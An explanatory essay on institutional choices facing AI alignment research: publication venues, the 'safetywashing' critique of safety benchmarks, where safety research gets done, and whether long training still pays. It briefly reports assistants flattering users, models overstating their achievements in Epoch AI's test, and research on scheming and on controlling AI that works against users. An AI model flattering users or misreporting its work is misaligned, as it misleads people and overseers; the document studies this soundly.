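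Companies often profit from alignment research because its results can also improve their products, whereas a company gains little from learning that its hiring software is unfair. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce more of those. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique, which helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use.

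Companies therefore adopt some alignment methods without pressure from campaigners or regulators. This makes outside use easy to achieve, but it is weak evidence of safety because customers may like a method that leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), whose work MATS features on its website, found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. This was partly because training rewarded the answers people preferred, and people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

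## Which institutional choices does alignment face?

Alignment's institutions are young and its funding is growing fast, so its organisers still face decisions that the fairness, health and climate communities made years ago: where to publish, how far to rely on benchmarks, which organisations to fund, how closely to work with fairness researchers, and whether training that takes years is still worthwhile. Some critics also doubt that the field should grow so quickly.

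### A separate venue or the mainstream conferences?

Almost all peer-reviewed safety papers appear at mainstream venues, whose standards may not suit the subject. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research aims for good average results and gives little credit for negative results or for attempts to break a published method. Alignment researchers need to know about the worst cases. A method that cuts a chatbot's harmful answers from 1% to 0.1% would look impressive in a results table, but a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would still give 1,000 harmful ones.

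Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are setting up a journal for work they think existing venues serve badly. In *An Alignment Journal*, they promise fast review of foundational research by paid reviewers. According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, authors could submit at any time, and editors would look for reviewers across the whole research community instead of in one conference's pool. This could help theorists in agent foundations, who publish so few conference papers that few conference reviewers are likely to know the subject well.

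The journal would be archival, so nobody could publish the same paper there and at NeurIPS. An established theorist may not mind, but a doctoral student looking for a job probably would, at least until hiring committees have heard of the journal.

People who favour the mainstream venues worry that alignment researchers talk too much to one another. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Language-processing researchers also complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering old methods. A reviewer from language processing could point this out, but a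 new venue would not fix the problem if it drew its reviewers from the same small group.

Some researchers find both options too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in work on the newest models. Preprints and blog posts are quicker, but readers have to judge their quality themselves.

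A special track is a compromise between a separate venue and a conference's main program. AAAI's 2026 conference had one on AI alignment, alongside its track on social impact. FAccT's history suggests that a separate venue doesn't have to draw a subject away from mainstream conferences, since ethics research kept its share there. It also suggests that inviting other disciplines is not enough to get them to come.

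### Benchmarks and "safetywashing"

Supporters of safety benchmarks argue that they would show which methods work, give students a clear problem to compete on, and give regulators something to measure. The main objection is that many existing safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
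2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for 71% of the variation, so they treated it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

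They adjusted every safety score so that higher meant safer. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on overseeing AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
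| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. TruthfulQA and ETHICS are therefore at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test. A company that trains a larger model on more data can expect both scores to rise without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks, and they call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

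The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is always 95% confident and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

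Truthful answers are valuable even if they come from a larger model. The high correlation suggests only that companies will improve truthfulness anyway, so safety researchers may achieve more by working on problems that get worse with scale, such as sycophancy. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

A benchmark tied to capability can still help researchers compare two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but think that researchers soon forget such conditions. Their example is a bias test with two parts, one of which mainly checks whether a model can answer a question when the text contains the answer. The test's makers included that part for contrast, but Google DeepMind reported the score on it as a safety result.

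The follow-up *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that even a single benchmark can look good or bad depending on how it is scored. It tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. One way to score R-Judge is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the safe and unsafe records. Models that did well on a general knowledge test also tended to have higher balanced accuracy (a correlation of 71%), but they were hardly better at recognising the safe records as safe (a correlation of 16%).

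R-Judge's official score has a different fault, which is that a program can outscore some models by calling every record unsafe. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that calls everything unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

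The agent benchmarks also give conflicting results about which models are safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes, but it recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks, typically with a fixed set of prompts. Only two were designed to find unforeseen failures. Most (79%) relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which don't reflect how often a problem comes up. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Because hateful requests are nearly three times as common in real conversations, about six times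 as many would get through.

These critics all want to keep benchmarks, but they want designers to report how closely scores correlate with capability, state what each test leaves out, and choose metrics on which a trivial program cannot score well. Fairness researchers' long reliance on the Adult dataset is a good reason to fix such faults early, before hundreds of papers depend on comparisons with the old scores.

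### Universities, independent institutes or companies?

Safety researchers at AI companies can work on the strongest models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* suggests some of these jobs because a lot of important safety work happens at these companies. Company research also gets more attention than university research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers on generative AI. The company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the university papers, though some of that gap may reflect the companies' fame.

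A donor also has to ask whether a company would do the research without a grant. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful:

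| Area | Papers | Would a company want to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, because it makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Probably, because it attracts staff and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, because customers want reliable systems |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Yes, because governments increasingly ask for them |
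| Safety by design | 2 | Not much, because it is slow and speculative |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Not much, because it may bring bad publicity and legal risk |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Partly, but it is often unclear who is to blame for a failure |

The other eight papers were on power-seeking, honesty and removing dangerous knowledge from models.

Delaney and colleagues expected the last three areas in the table to remain neglected. Safety by design means looking for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than current neural networks. Model organisms are simple models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. A donor who funds any of the three areas is less likely to duplicate what companies will do anyway. But the analysis leaves out how promising each area is, and an area can be neglected because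 it is a dead end.

The counts also exclude unpublished work and some published work, such as Google DeepMind research on interacting systems that did not meet the search criteria. The predictions are now more than two years old. Delaney and colleagues saw no strong reason for companies to lose interest in interpretability, but Transformer reports that Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

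Outside funding for safety evaluations is useful even though companies have good reasons to do this research. A company may make its own safety test too easy. It could pay an independent tester, but the tester might also be lenient with a customer, as financial auditors sometimes have been.

Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people started. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that companies focus more on work before a model's release than on problems that appear afterwards, such as bias.

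Universities offer more freedom, but they cannot afford to train the largest models, and a typical computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Some subjects still suit universities, and Delaney and colleagues suggest interpretability, which researchers can study on smaller models and publish on easily.

Independent institutes are faster than universities, have no products to sell, and can develop an idea until companies take an interest. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. The sample of company papers contained none on this subject, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. However, these institutes depend on a few donors, many of whom belong to the same social circles as the researchers. People may hesitate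 to criticise a popular idea if their friends work on it and fund it.

Government institutes are a fourth option. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three institutes, in the UK, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies that test advanced models but have no power to regulate. They have worked closely with AI companies, and some analysts worry that this could make them less impartial.

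The experience of the three communities suggests that slow work is better funded by public or philanthropic money. The NIH has supported PhysioNet since 1999, while Twitter and Microsoft closed ethics teams within a few years of building them up.

### Joining forces with fairness researchers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want safety and ethics researchers to cooperate on specific problems without having to agree on politics or philosophy. They suggest joint attempts to break a model, workshops where the two sides debate their disagreements, and tests that both fields design together. They warn that otherwise each field will reinvent the other's ideas, and problems that fall between them, such as safeguards that make a model more biased, will get too little attention.

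Fairness researchers also have some tests that alignment researchers could use. The three main bias benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had fairly low correlations with capability, between −37% and 33%. By that standard, they are better safety benchmarks than TruthfulQA.

The case for a narrow scope rests partly on division of labour. Araujo and colleagues point out that existing government agencies can deal with AI's effects in their own sectors, but the most advanced models change so quickly that work on them benefits from a dedicated body. Some analysts think this specialisation leads the institutes to neglect fairness and bias. The argument for specialising also applies to small research organisations. If ten people who study deception in AI systems also take on hiring discrimination, they may do both badly.

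Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves see advantages in keeping some distance between communities. Separate communities can pursue different ideas without having to compromise, and researchers who stay out of disputes about values may protect their funding from political conflict. The risk to funding is real in the United States after the federal cuts of 2025.

Sharing a conference is easier than merging or staying apart, but it may not achieve much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe events where each group presents its priorities in its own sessions and nobody asks difficult questions. FAccT has had difficulty mixing disciplines, so an alignment conference that invited fairness researchers would probably also need shared projects to benefit much.

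### Does slow training still pay?

A doctorate takes about five years, and a researcher's job may be very different by the time a student who starts now graduates. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even so, if anything like that growth continues, AI may be doing much of the research before that student finishes.

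Other evidence suggests that AI systems are still poor at inventing new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined whether two models could match a recent human-invented training method they had not seen by inventing their own. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

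These results are compatible because a model can lead a lot of routine work without being able to invent a good method. Neither result is specifically about alignment, and both may soon be out of date.

A simple example shows how much depends on the timeline. Suppose that one person takes a short fellowship and starts research almost immediately, while another spends five years on a doctorate and is then twice as productive. Suppose also that human research stops being useful once AI takes over, either three or 15 years from now. Measured in years of work at the first person's rate, their output is:

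| | AI takes over in 3 years | AI takes over in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship | 3 | 15 |
| Five-year doctorate | 0 | (15 − 5) × 2 = 20 |

If *p* is the probability of the short timeline, the fellowship produces 3*p* + 15(1 − *p*) on average and the doctorate 20(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 62.5%, so someone who thinks the short timeline is less likely than that should prefer the doctorate.

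The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. If the doctorate makes a person only 1.5 times as productive, the two routes tie on the long timeline, and the fellowship is better whenever there is any chance of the short one. But doctoral students also do research while they train. If each year of a doctorate is worth half a year of the first person's work, and the graduate is again twice as productive, the break-even probability rises to about 83%. Work done on a short timeline may also be more valuable because there is less time to prevent a disaster, which would favour the fellowship.

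The assumption that people stop being useful is probably too strong. In Epoch AI's test, the models overstated their achievements in their reports, and someone had to know enough to notice. If AI systems produce far more alignment research, the field may need more people who can judge whether it is right, which takes years to learn. But a doctorate would prepare students poorly for that job if they spent five years doing by hand what a model will soon do in an afternoon.

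Recruiting people who already have the skills may be quicker. Levine is trying to interest working mathematicians, who have finished their doctorates and may need only a good problem and some background reading. Levine used AI to help write the invitation. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with more safety research over time, and thought companies would benefit most because they can use their best models before anyone else. So donors could also help university researchers by paying for access to strong models.

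The health community's experience supports keeping some investments that take decades to produce results, since most of PhysioNet's growth came after its first two decades. But health researchers never had to plan for AI taking over their work within a few years.

### Can growth do harm?

Growth may lower standards, because plentiful money gives researchers a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research. Ren and colleagues say that people do this in grant applications, and that readers often assume a paper is about safety because a famous safety researcher wrote it. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, joked that academics were taking up the subject partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

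Small fields can have low standards too. Transformer describes a paper that compared research on whether AI systems secretly scheme against people with 50-year-old studies of language in apes. The paper warned that a small, close-knit group of authors may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially if they already believe the danger is real. More researchers would help if they came from outside this group and were willing to repeat its experiments.

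Growth could also spread a mistaken assumption. Eric Drexler argued, in a reply to the forum discussion *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (guneyulasturker, 2025), that safety researchers treat capable AI systems as if they must resemble animals, each with a single viewpoint, and neglect other designs that could be safer. If he is right, sending thousands of people through courses based on that assumption would make it harder to correct.

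The other worry is that alignment research speeds up AI itself, whereas a better sepsis alert does not make sepsis more dangerous. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between research on AI safety and research on capabilities. Interpretability may help engineers design stronger models, and people who test for dangerous abilities often have to improve a model's performance on the task first. Some critics conclude that nobody should take a safety job at a leading AI company, because even a well-meaning employee helps the company build systems that no one can control.

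One reply is that these companies would make their models more useful anyway, so a few more safety researchers would barely speed this up and may greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible for most individual researchers, but less so for a discovery as important as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another reply is that a more careful company should have the strongest models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* includes this argument but points out that it cannot be true of every company at once.

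The danger of speeding up AI also depends on the kind of research. Work on human feedback made up 39% of the companies' safety papers and has obvious commercial value. But Delaney and colleagues expected that removing dangerous knowledge from a model would do little to make it more useful, and that some ways of limiting power-seeking would make it less useful. Funders worried about this danger could support more research like that, which companies have less reason to pay for.
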